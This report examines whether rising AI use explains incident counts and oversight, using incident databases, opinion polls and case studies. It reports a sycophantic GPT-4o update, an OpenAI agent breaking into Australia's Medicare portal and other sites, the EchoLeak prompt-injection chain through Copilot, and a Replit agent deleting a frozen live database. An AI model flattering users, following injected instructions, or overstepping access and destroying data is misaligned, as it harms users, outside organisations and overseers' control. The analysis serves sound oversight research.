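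Editors' limited time is unlikely to be the main reason for the slow growth. The AI Incident Database's 2025 total averages about seven incidents a week, and someone has to read the reports and write an entry for each. The OECD's software could process far more stories, yet the OECD's count grew at nearly the same rate. The change in the OECD's method makes this comparison less certain. Both databases depend on the press, so saturation would affect both.

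Counting only the most serious cases could help separate these explanations, because journalists are less likely to ignore a death than a false citation. If deaths linked to AI also grew much more slowly than use, that would be better evidence of falling risk. Simon Mylius and colleagues have released a tool that uses a language model to sort the AI Incident Database by type of harm and severity, though Booth notes that they have not yet fully validated it.

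### Which harms grew

Mylius's tool shows that reports of people deliberately using AI to do harm, especially for scams and disinformation, have risen eightfold since 2022, while total incidents rose about 3.5-fold over roughly the same period. Reports of harm, including delusions, from people's interactions with chatbots also increased in 2025, while reports of discrimination and AI-generated misinformation fell.

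Since 2023, incidents involving deepfake video have outnumbered those involving self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation combined. Booth notes that this increase coincided with rapid improvements in the quality and availability of deepfakes, so better technology may explain it just as well as the number of users does. More than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown developer. A victim may know that a fake video appeared on Facebook but not which tool produced it, so researchers can't calculate how often these incidents occur relative to the use of any particular product.

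OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It finds that some themes took up a growing share of coverage, some a shrinking share, and others came and went. A theme's share can shrink while its number of reports grows. For example, a theme that fell from 20% of the monitor's entries in 2022 to 10% in 2025 would still have risen from about 18 entries a month to 32.

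### Incidents as a share of AI news

According to the OECD's live page, incidents seem to be getting more attention but have "gone down as a share of all AI news". *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a January presentation on the monitor, describes the share as stable. Both findings suggest that incident reports have grown no faster than AI news overall.

The proportion of AI news that covers incidents helps correct the impression that the press has become fixated on AI's failures. It doesn't measure safety, because AI news also includes product launches, share prices and new data centres. If incidents rose by 50% while other events doubled the total amount of AI news, the proportion would fall by 25%, even though companies and governments would have more incidents to deal with.

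### Late additions and under-searched regions

The AI Incident Database added 109 incidents between February and April 2026 and 148 between May and July, an increase of 36%. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) warns against treating such figures as a measure of how often harm occurred, because editors add many incidents long after they happen. The May to July additions include a wrongful arrest from 2021 and an earthquake warning that failed in 2023.

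A single search can substantially change the database's totals. After noticing reports of AI-generated videos around an election in Kosovo, Atherton searched back through the local press for older cases that foreign media had missed. The database's count of political influence incidents rose from 16 in one three-month period to 25 in the next, but 14 of the 25 came from Kosovo. Without them, the count would have fallen to 11.

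In the *AI Incident Roundup* for February to April 2026, Atherton describes similar searches across the Balkans. These searches turned up fake advertisements from 2024 in which well-known Croatians and Bulgarians appeared to promote medical products. Two years later, these cases raised the count for 2024. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) also notes that totals for past years keep changing.

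Other countries may have just as many unrecorded cases. The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026) reports an estimate that 27.5% of working-age people in developed countries used generative AI in early 2026, compared with 15.4% in the developing world and 17.8% overall. On these figures, about 70% of users live in the developing world. A database that draws mainly on English-language news could therefore miss much of the harm. Its count could also rise for years as editors search more countries, even if AI use stopped growing.

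### What Americans say about AI

AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, surveyed 2,140 American adults in September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought it was developing "too fast".

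Offering a "not sure" option makes little difference to this result. In the February survey reported in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 16% of respondents chose that option, but 63% still answered "too quickly" and 19% thought the pace was about right.

Other changes in wording matter more. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that recruited people at random rather than letting anyone sign up. The table also takes Gallup's negative figure from Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's results from its own *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*.

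| Survey in 2026 | Subject of the question | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | Concern or excitement about AI in daily life | 52% | 9% |
| Gallup, May | More harm or more good | Nearly 40% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac, March | More harm or more good | 55% | 34% |
| Annenberg, June–July | Effect on the US over ten years | 42% | 17% |
| Ipsos, October | Bad or good for society | 17% "extremely bad" | 2% "extremely good" |

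Pew let people answer that they were equally concerned and excited, and 37% did. Roser notes that fewer people report a positive view when a survey offers a middle answer, which probably explains why only 9% were positive in Gallup's survey but 34% were in Quinnipiac's. Negative views still outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys.

Some of this worry is about what AI may become rather than how many people use it now. In September 2026, Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Of those polled, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely could still be somewhat concerned about it. Even so, the answers fit the rival explanation, that capability drives demand for oversight, better than the one based on user numbers.

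### Opinion as use grew

Americans' concern about AI jumped in 2023 and then levelled off, rather than rising steadily as it should have if wider use made people more worried. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports that the share who felt more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023. It then stayed between 50% and 52% until 2026, while ChatGPT's weekly users grew about tenfold and the AI Incident Database's annual count more than doubled. The 2021 figure isn't fully comparable because Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" that year.

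Ipsos (2026) similarly reports, from surveys in 32 countries, that attitudes toward AI shifted suddenly between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared, and have changed little since. The arrival of a surprising new product may therefore have affected opinion more than the later growth to hundreds of millions of users.

Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to nearly 40% in 2026, after two years of improving attitudes. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found that opinion worsened while use increased. But AI use grew throughout the period Gallup covers, so growth alone can't explain why opinion first improved and then worsened.

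### Whether users want more oversight

Frequent AI users tend to worry about it less. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup and Microsoft survey in 37 countries in which frequent users generally trusted AI more and felt more positive about it. Gallup's researchers don't know whether using AI makes people more comfortable with it or people who already trust it are more willing to use it. The survey measured trust only in the accuracy of AI's answers, and someone might trust a chatbot's facts but not the company that stores the conversation.

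The American trend is a rough test of these explanations. Suppose that 30% of daily users and 60% of everyone else are worried, and that daily users grow from 10% to 30% of the population. If using AI reduced worry, the overall share of worried people should fall from 57% to 51%. Pew has found no such fall, so many of the newer users may be as worried as before. Alternatively, AI may have reassured its users while bad news made everyone more anxious.

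AP-NORC has found that young Americans lead in adopting AI, but nearly half of those aged 18 to 29 told Gallup that it does more harm than good, a larger share than among American adults overall.

Worry about AI is also different from wanting it regulated. In the Annenberg survey, 65% of Americans said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents. Optimists were less likely to say this, but 43% of people who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country still did, according to ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse*. If frequent users resemble these optimists, growth in use could slightly reduce public demand for oversight. The surveys don't test this directly, because they compare people by their hopes for AI rather than by how often they use it.

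Comparisons between countries are mixed too. Gault reports that positive feelings about AI generally rose with adoption, but that negative feelings outweighed positive ones in the United States, Egypt and Palestine. The Netherlands, Canada, Britain, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta were also among the most worried countries, a pattern Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West". Wealth, politics and news coverage also differ between these countries, so the survey can't isolate the effect of AI use.

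*How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* (Lau and Nugroho, 2026) explains that Gallup began the survey because no standardised worldwide data on attitudes to AI existed. Later rounds could show whether opinion changes within each country as more people use AI. Older surveys cover fewer countries and show mixed changes in opinion. The share of people worldwide who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, but anxiety also rose, according to the public opinion chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

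### From opinion to political pressure

In an AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten Americans said the government should treat keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important. Respondents could rate several goals as important without choosing between them, and about half gave the same priority to technological innovation, which stricter rules might slow.

Asking people to choose between two options can also change which groups seem most cautious. In a January 2026 Fox News poll, voters under 30 were less likely than average to say the use of AI was moving too fast. A month earlier, Fox News had asked whether the United States should develop AI carefully or advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten voters chose the careful approach, and those under 30 were more likely to do so than those over 65.

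Elections may do little to turn these opinions into oversight. AP-NORC found that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job. Voters who want stricter rules but see no difference between the parties have little reason to change their vote. Voters also disagree about who should oversee AI. In the December Fox News poll, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president.

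## Case reports of incidents and the changes that followed

Public worry about AI has been fairly steady since 2023, but companies and governments have often changed how they oversee it within weeks of a single incident. The five incidents below are from 2025 and 2026. In some, the company's tests or monitoring missed the problem. In others, staff or software detected it, but the company made a poor decision or waited too long to tell anyone.

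### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o, then the chatbot's default model. The new version was overly agreeable. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to an earlier OpenAI post preserved by the Longterm Wiki.

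The fault came from training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, receives scores, and becomes more likely to write the kind that score well. OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The company believes that this and several other changes together weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

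OpenAI's standard tests of the finished update generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. The group seemed to like the update. None of the tests required for release measured flattery. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, but this model could harm people who had done nothing wrong.

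Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, because the measurements were positive and the testers had only an impression. A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, because it would have measured people's preference for flattery more precisely.

OpenAI monitored early use and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it had decided the model was not behaving acceptably. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users had complained publicly about the chatbot's tone (The Decoder, *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone*, 2025).

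Wide use probably helped OpenAI find the fault quickly, because millions of people could see it over the same weekend. A fault that appeared only in long conversations with people in crisis would affect far fewer users, and they might be less likely to recognise it or complain.

On 2 May, eight days after the release began, OpenAI announced changes to its approval process. Problems with a model's personality or honesty could now block a release, even if A/B tests looked good. The company promised to add tests for flattery and give more weight to testers' impressions. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release and to announce even small updates, since it had not announced this one. The programmer Simon Willison had called OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin", but he compared the second to a good report on a technical outage (Willison, 2025).

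OpenAI gave two reasons for treating such faults more seriously: so many people now depended on its models, and people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. The shift toward personal advice could have made flattery more dangerous even without any new users. OpenAI had also discussed the risk of flattery for some time before the update without adding a test for it. Growth may have made the problem more important, but the company changed its release process only after a public failure.

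### The Raine family's lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, about two weeks before the GPT-4o update. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him during months of conversation. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users that summer.

According to the family's complaint, OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The family alleges that the company neither stopped the conversations nor alerted anyone. OpenAI denied in court that ChatGPT had caused his death. It argued that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

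These accounts may be compatible. A chatbot can suggest a helpline in one message and give a harmful answer in another, and software can flag hundreds of messages without anyone being assigned to act on them. On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It also wrote that, to protect users' privacy, it did not refer self-harm cases to the police.

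OpenAI introduced parental controls on 29 September, 34 days after the lawsuit. OpenAI says parents can link their account to a teenager's and adjust its settings, but can't read the conversations. If software and trained reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, the company may notify the parents by email, text message or phone notification, sharing only the information they need to keep the teenager safe. A flag could now lead to someone outside the company learning about the danger, a step the family alleges was missing. But when a campaign group later posed as children in crisis, the alerts almost never arrived.

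Parental controls can't protect teenagers whose parents don't use them, or who open a second account. In September 2025 OpenAI also announced a system to estimate from users' activity whether they are under 18, and began introducing it widely in January 2026. Users it identifies as minors get stricter safeguards, and adults can prove their age if the system is wrong. If it misclassified 1% of a billion adults as minors, ten million people would have to prove their age or accept the stricter safeguards.

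ChatGPT operated for almost three years without parental controls while its audience grew from a million people to hundreds of millions. OpenAI then introduced the controls within five weeks of the Raines' lawsuit, which suggests that the lawsuit and the publicity affected the timing much more than growth did. However, OpenAI may already have been developing them, and it also faced other pressure. In September, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they protected children who used their chatbots, and Adam Raine's father testified before a Senate committee.

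Growth in use may still help explain why such a case arose. OpenAI later estimated that more than a million users a week showed signs of suicidal intent. With that many, at least one family was likely to find disturbing conversations after a death, whether or not the chatbot had contributed to it. Seven more lawsuits over suicides and severe mental health crises followed in California in November, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits Over ChatGPT's Role in Suicides and Mental Health Crises* (2025). The increase could mean that more people were being harmed, or that other families and their lawyers had learned from the Raine case that they could sue.

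### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot from X's owner xAI, to edit photographs of real women to show them in bikinis or transparent clothing. A user could reply to a woman's photograph with the request, and Grok would post the result publicly.

Because Grok posted the images publicly, outsiders could count them without the company's help. Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher, counted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour during one 24-hour period. The *New York Times* estimated that Grok had posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated a total of about three million sexualised images of women, men and children in 11 days.

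| Estimate | Period | Sexualised images | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oh | 5–6 January | About 161,000 | 161,000 |
| *New York Times* | 31 December–8 January | At least 1.8 million | 200,000 |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December–8 January | 3 million | 273,000 |

The gap between the last two estimates is too large to be explained by sampling error. The Center examined 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok had posted and classed 65% as sexualised, which gives a margin of error of less than one percentage point. The *Times* counted only images of women, and the two may also have defined "sexualised" differently, so that a picture of a woman in a swimsuit might count under only one of the definitions.

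The estimate for children is less precise. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, which implies about 23,000 in total, but sampling error alone means the true number could be between 19,000 and 28,000. The researchers had the images but not the original requests, so they couldn't tell how many of the people shown had consented.

xAI reported about 600 million monthly users across X and Grok in January 2026, and that number could not have changed much in two weeks. According to the *Times*, however, Grok had posted only about 300,000 images of any kind in the nine days before 31 December, when Elon Musk, who controls xAI, shared a picture of himself in a bikini. It posted 4.4 million in the next nine days, more than 14 times as many. An easy editing feature and a fashion for using it therefore explain the sudden increase far better than growth in users does. A large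 audience still made the harm worse, because each image could spread quickly and more women had photographs on the site for others to edit.

xAI first restricted the feature on 9 January by limiting image requests on X to paying subscribers. Critics objected that this let people pay to keep making the images. On 14 January, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and that this would apply to subscribers too. In early February, however, reporters from Reuters found that the Grok chatbot would still make sexualised pictures of people even after they told it that the subjects did not consent.

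Governments acted while these changes were under way. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January, and the European Commission opened its own two weeks later. The Commission wanted to know whether X had assessed the risks before adding Grok's features in the EU, which X must do because of the size of its audience. X's user numbers therefore gave the Commission stronger powers to investigate the flood of images, regardless of what had started it.

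### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in western Canada. She then killed five students and a staff member at a local school before killing herself. About two dozen others were injured.

OpenAI's software had flagged her ChatGPT account eight months earlier, in June 2025, for what one lawsuit describes as "gun violence activity and planning". OpenAI closed the account but did not contact the police. She opened another, which OpenAI says it did not know about until after the shooting (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*).

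The software had therefore found one dangerous account among those of about 700 million weekly users, and people at the company had reviewed it. The most important failures came later, when OpenAI decided not to refer the case and closing the account did not stop her from using ChatGPT. It's less clear why the company missed the second account. Mark Follman, a journalist at *Mother Jones* who reviewed much of her chat history, asked OpenAI whether its systems had ever flagged that account, but the company declined to answer his questions about the reporting, according to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026).

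The families of seven victims sued OpenAI in April 2026, and 30 people who were at the school filed further complaints in September. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the conversations a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Canadian police. According to the September complaints, the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. One complaint makes this allegation "on information and belief", which means that the plaintiff believes it but doesn't know it directly.

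OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision. He said the investigators report to him and denied that politics or public relations influenced such cases. In the parts of his statement that Bond quotes, Kwon doesn't address whether the investigators had recommended a referral. Separately, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that some safety staff had wanted to alert the police. It therefore seems likely that the staff disagreed, but who made the final decision and why remains disputed.

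The right remedy depends on why OpenAI did not refer the account. If executives overruled trained investigators to protect the company's image, the investigators would need more independence, or the law would have to require some referrals. If staff followed a rule that was too strict, the company could fix much of the problem by changing the rule. OpenAI said after the shooting that the account had not met its threshold of an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others.

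OpenAI's revised criteria still refer to an imminent and credible risk, but OpenAI describes them as flexible enough to cover users who never mention a target, weapon or time. Someone who repeatedly describes attacking a school without naming one could now meet the criteria. Experts in mental health and behaviour help staff with difficult cases. OpenAI has said it would refer Van Rootselaar's first account to the police if it discovered the account today. It has also improved its detection of people who return after a ban.

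OpenAI published this explanation the evening before the first seven lawsuits were filed, according to OPB's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised to the town for not alerting the police. The number of people using ChatGPT probably had little direct effect on these changes. OpenAI had detected the shooter's account when ChatGPT had fewer users, and the company changed its response only after people died.

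An earlier referral might not have prevented the attack. The police had already visited the family's home several times over concerns about Van Rootselaar's mental health, and had once taken guns from the house and later returned them. But evidence that she was planning violence might have led them to treat those earlier visits differently. OpenAI missed an opportunity to alert the police, though it is unclear how likely they were to act on a referral.

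Wider reporting raises strong privacy objections. After the shooting, OpenAI warned that referring too many people to the police could distress young users and their families when officers arrived unannounced. A visit from armed police can also be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis. People frightened by their own violent thoughts might stop discussing them, or switch to an unmonitored model on their own computer. A legal duty to report could make these problems worse if companies, fearing lawsuits, sent the police many false positives.

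These objections are weaker for accounts like Van Rootselaar's first one. Reviewers had already read the conversations and considered them serious enough to close the account, so a referral would not have required the company to search anyone else's messages. However, it would have passed her conversations to people who could go to her home. How much a reporting duty for such accounts would intrude on other users depends on how many accounts OpenAI closes for violence each year, and the company doesn't publish that number.

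Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, objects to letting companies decide which cases to refer to the police, because the people who check the safety systems also make money from them. An independent body could review a sample of the cases a company decided not to refer. It would see private conversations, but far fewer than the police would receive if companies had to report every suspicion.

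### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent ran on a model that OpenAI had not released, so nobody was using that model through ChatGPT.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the Australian government gave to parliament. OpenAI had asked an agent that lacked the usual safeguards of public models to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent failed to obtain private data from another health agency and turned to the Medicare site. It found a way to run commands on the site's server, then read internal program files and settings and created a small test file.

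OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the portal's contents as non-sensitive statistics, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). So the direct harm was probably small, but an agent with the same abilities could do much more damage on a website that held personal records.

The Medicare breach remained unknown for weeks. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The review followed the revelation that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, an American technology company, as Pearlman (2026) reports in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. The Hugging Face incident therefore led OpenAI to find the Medicare breach.

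OpenAI waited another 29 days before telling anyone in Australia. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, at an address the agency uses for security tips from the public. Staff opened the message about 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the government's main cybersecurity officials learned of the breach nine days after the email. Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, 97 days after it happened.

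Kwon told a parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, but should have informed those affected much sooner. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Unlike Grok's images, which anyone could see, the Medicare breach left no public trace, so oversight depended almost entirely on the company whose agent had caused the problem.

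This breach came from one agent's persistence and ability to act on its own, not from the number of users. But the number of agent runs also mattered. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which agents did things their users did not intend. If those incidents all came from the billions of runs that the company reviewed, only about one run in tens of millions affected an outside organisation. Even at that rate, a developer that runs agents billions of times could cause dozens of breaches before releasing a model to anyone.

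OpenAI said in the autumn that its review of agent runs covered about 50 petabytes of data and cost more than $500,000 a day. The company used its own models to read the records because no human team could read that much. A better-designed system might flag unauthorised access while an agent is still running, which would reduce the need to search old records and warn the affected organisation earlier.

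OpenAI has promised to notify organisations immediately about future breaches and to provide regular updates. It's also reviewing its agents' tests as far back as November 2025 and will add monitoring during the training of new models. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the inquiry that his company would report such a breach within days. Both companies said they would welcome a legal duty to report.

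The Australian government set up a task force and a rapid review, and on 10 November it accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that the government published the recommendations but not the findings. One recommendation is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which is weaker than the mandate suggested by the headline of The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government also wants a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties". The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

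The breach probably sped up these plans, which were already under way. Albanese had announced an AI office earlier in 2026. In an August survey, before the public knew about the breach, 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity. The breach gave a government already considering rules a domestic example involving one of the country's most trusted institutions.

### Why publicity matters

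Companies often knew about a problem, or had signs of one, long before the public did. They announced changes fairly quickly once the public knew.

| Incident | Users at the time | From the company's first sign to public knowledge | From public knowledge to the first announced change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 500 million weekly | Days | Days |
| Adam Raine's death | 700 million weekly when his parents sued | More than 4 months, on the family's account | A week or less |
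| Grok's images | 600 million monthly | None, because the images were public | 11 days or less |
| Tumbler Ridge | 700 million weekly when OpenAI flagged the account | 8 months | About a week |
| Medicare breach | None, for the unreleased model | 6 weeks | 12 days or less |

The number of users barely changed during the short periods in the last column, so growth can't explain why the companies acted when they did. Growth may have made it more likely that something would go wrong, or that journalists would care about it. But the Medicare breach produced a strong response with no public users, which suggests that a large user base isn't necessary. An important victim, such as a national health system, can attract as much attention.

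An announced change may not prevent the next incident. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI made it possible for concerns about a model's behaviour to block a release, but those rules covered public releases and would not necessarily have stopped an internal agent from attacking a website. Companies tend to fix the stage where they last failed, and a different product can then fail at another stage.

Case reports can't show how often incidents happen or how often they lead to reform. Suppose a thousand serious incidents happened in a year and ten led to new rules. If journalists investigated those ten and only ten of the others, half of the incidents they investigated would have led to new rules, although the true share was 1%. Four of the five incidents here involve OpenAI. This could be because it has so many users, because its safeguards are worse than its rivals', or because reporters pay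 more attention to it.

Some incidents might never become public if employees did not speak to reporters. OpenAI did not confirm that a group of its agents had hijacked a German wiki until Reuters had written about it, Fortune (2026) reports. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, while OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had done so.

Researchers could get a fairer sample by surveying all the organisations that OpenAI has notified about its agents, including those that never appeared in the news. They could ask how serious each incident was and whether the organisation changed anything afterwards. If most changed nothing, the Australian response would look like an exception.

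## Surveys and incidents from business use

Surveys can reach companies whose problems with AI never became public. Stanford HAI reports that the consulting firm McKinsey has twice asked organisations whether they had experienced an AI incident, and 8% said yes both times. Businesses used more AI in the second year, so the steady 8% seems to count against the idea that wider use brings more harm. But among the organisations that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%.

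The latest round covered about 500 organisations between December 2025 and January 2026, according to McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026). Only about 40 of them reported an incident, so eight organisations could account for the rise from 30% to 50%. Respondents were responsible for AI governance, risk or investment, or had expertise in it. They probably knew about more incidents than other managers would, but some were judging their own work, and McKinsey sells advice on the subject.

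### Breach studies and official surveys

IBM's yearly breach study gives a much higher figure because it covers only organisations that had already suffered a data breach. In *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), about one in five of these organisations reported an attack on their AI models or applications. If 100 of 1,000 firms had a breach and 21 of those breaches involved AI, such a study would report 21%, although only 2.1% of all the firms were affected.

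According to Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026), which republishes an analysis from ComplexDiscovery (2026), the Ponemon Institute conducted 3,558 interviews for the study about breaches at 602 organisations in 16 countries and regions. IBM paid for the research and sells security products that the findings favour. The sample isn't random, and it changes every year, so a difference between two years may come from the choice of organisations.

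Britain's official survey has a better sample but fewer questions about AI. DSIT and the Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) covered a random sample of 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025. It included questions about cyber attacks of every kind and precautions against AI risks, but the published results don't separate out harm that a firm's own AI caused.

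Some figures on AI-related harm to businesses reflect criminals' use of AI rather than the businesses' own. In QBE's *1 in 3 businesses experience AI-enabled cyber attacks*, 29% of more than 6,000 businesses in 15 countries reported an AI-enabled cyber attack in the past year. A business that has never used AI can still receive an AI-written phishing email. QBE, which sells business insurance, also found that 63% of businesses worried about their suppliers' use of AI.

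### Unapproved tools

Security staff call the use of AI tools that an employer hasn't approved "shadow AI". For example, an employee might paste a customer list into a personal chatbot account just to finish a report on time. National Law Review's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026) cites findings from Verizon, a telecoms company that also sells security services, that 45% of employees regularly used AI on company devices and 67% of users did so through non-corporate accounts. If the second figure applies to regular users, a company with 1,000 employees would have about 300 who regularly use AI through accounts it doesn't manage.

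Most of those 300 people may never leak anything, since some requests, such as asking a chatbot for a synonym, reveal no secrets. Verizon ranks shadow AI third among the non-malicious insider actions it detected, and shadow AI's share of those actions quadrupled in a year. The increase may have occurred because employees used unapproved tools more often or because companies started looking for them. Verizon's report draws on more than 31,000 security incidents, according to ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026). Incidents can't show what share of employees use AI, so the 45% must come from other data.

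In IBM's study, the share of organisations with security incidents involving shadow AI rose from 20% to 43%. About half of these incidents led to lost or compromised data, and about one in five led to a regulatory fine. Breaches involving shadow AI cost an average of $5.39 million, 8% more than the average for all breaches. Shadow AI may not have caused the difference, because large companies have more employees who might use unapproved tools, and their breaches may cost more for other reasons. The researchers also extrapolated the costs from interviews instead of taking them from company accounts.

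Only 29% of the organisations regularly audited their systems for unapproved AI. Many of the others may have discovered these tools only while investigating a breach. Emerging Europe points out that an organisation might detect an analyst pasting customer records into a chatbot through network logs or expense claims for AI subscriptions, but not through a written policy.

### Wrong answers

Surveys measure concern about wrong answers better than they measure the resulting harm. In McKinsey's survey, the share of organisations that considered inaccuracy a relevant risk rose from 60% to 74%, and the share actively working to reduce it rose from 55% to 71%. The gap between concern and action was wider for AI systems taking unintended actions, which 44% considered a relevant risk but only 29% were working to reduce.

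An invented figure in a draft does little damage if an accountant corrects it before the report goes out. To measure harm, researchers would have to ask survey respondents how many errors reached customers or affected decisions.

The SANS Institute, which sells security training, found that the share of IT and security professionals actively using AI in their security work rose from 50% to 78% in a year, and that failures increased too, according to Journal of Accountancy's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks*. This fits the idea that more use leads to more failures. The rate per user would have risen only if failures grew by more than 56%, which is how much the share of professionals using AI grew.

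### EchoLeak and excessive access

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, documents and chats. In 2025, researchers at Aim Labs described a flaw, EchoLeak, that could have let an outsider extract company data by sending an employee an email, even if the employee didn't click on anything.

*EchoLeak* (2025) describes how several safeguards failed in sequence. Microsoft's classifier for detecting instructions hidden in outside text missed those in an outsider's email to an employee. Copilot could then follow those instructions while it had access to the employee's files. A second filter, meant to remove links from Copilot's answers, missed one way of writing them. The browser could then send data out while loading an image, because it was allowed to contact a Microsoft service that would pass the request on.

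Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw on its own servers, so customers didn't need to install anything, and it said none had been affected. EchoLeak was therefore a hazard rather than an incident under the OECD's definitions.

The possible damage at each company depended on what its employees could open. If a firm lets every employee read its payroll files, an attacker who tricks any employee's assistant might obtain them. IBM reports that 92% of organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper controls on access to their AI. But only 40% of all organisations in the study used access controls on AI models and data. If both figures refer to the same controls, about half of the organisations without an AI-related breach lacked them too. The difference between the two groups is still large, but it is a correlation, and organisations with poor access controls may have had other weaknesses.

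### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit, a company whose tools let people build software by describing it. He had frozen the project, meaning that nothing should change, but the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Lemkin noticed the deletion and described it on social media.

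The freeze failed because the agent could still change live data. Replit responded by automatically separating test databases from live ones, improving its tools for restoring data, and developing a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. Separating the databases is probably the strongest of these controls, because it works even if the agent ignores instructions.

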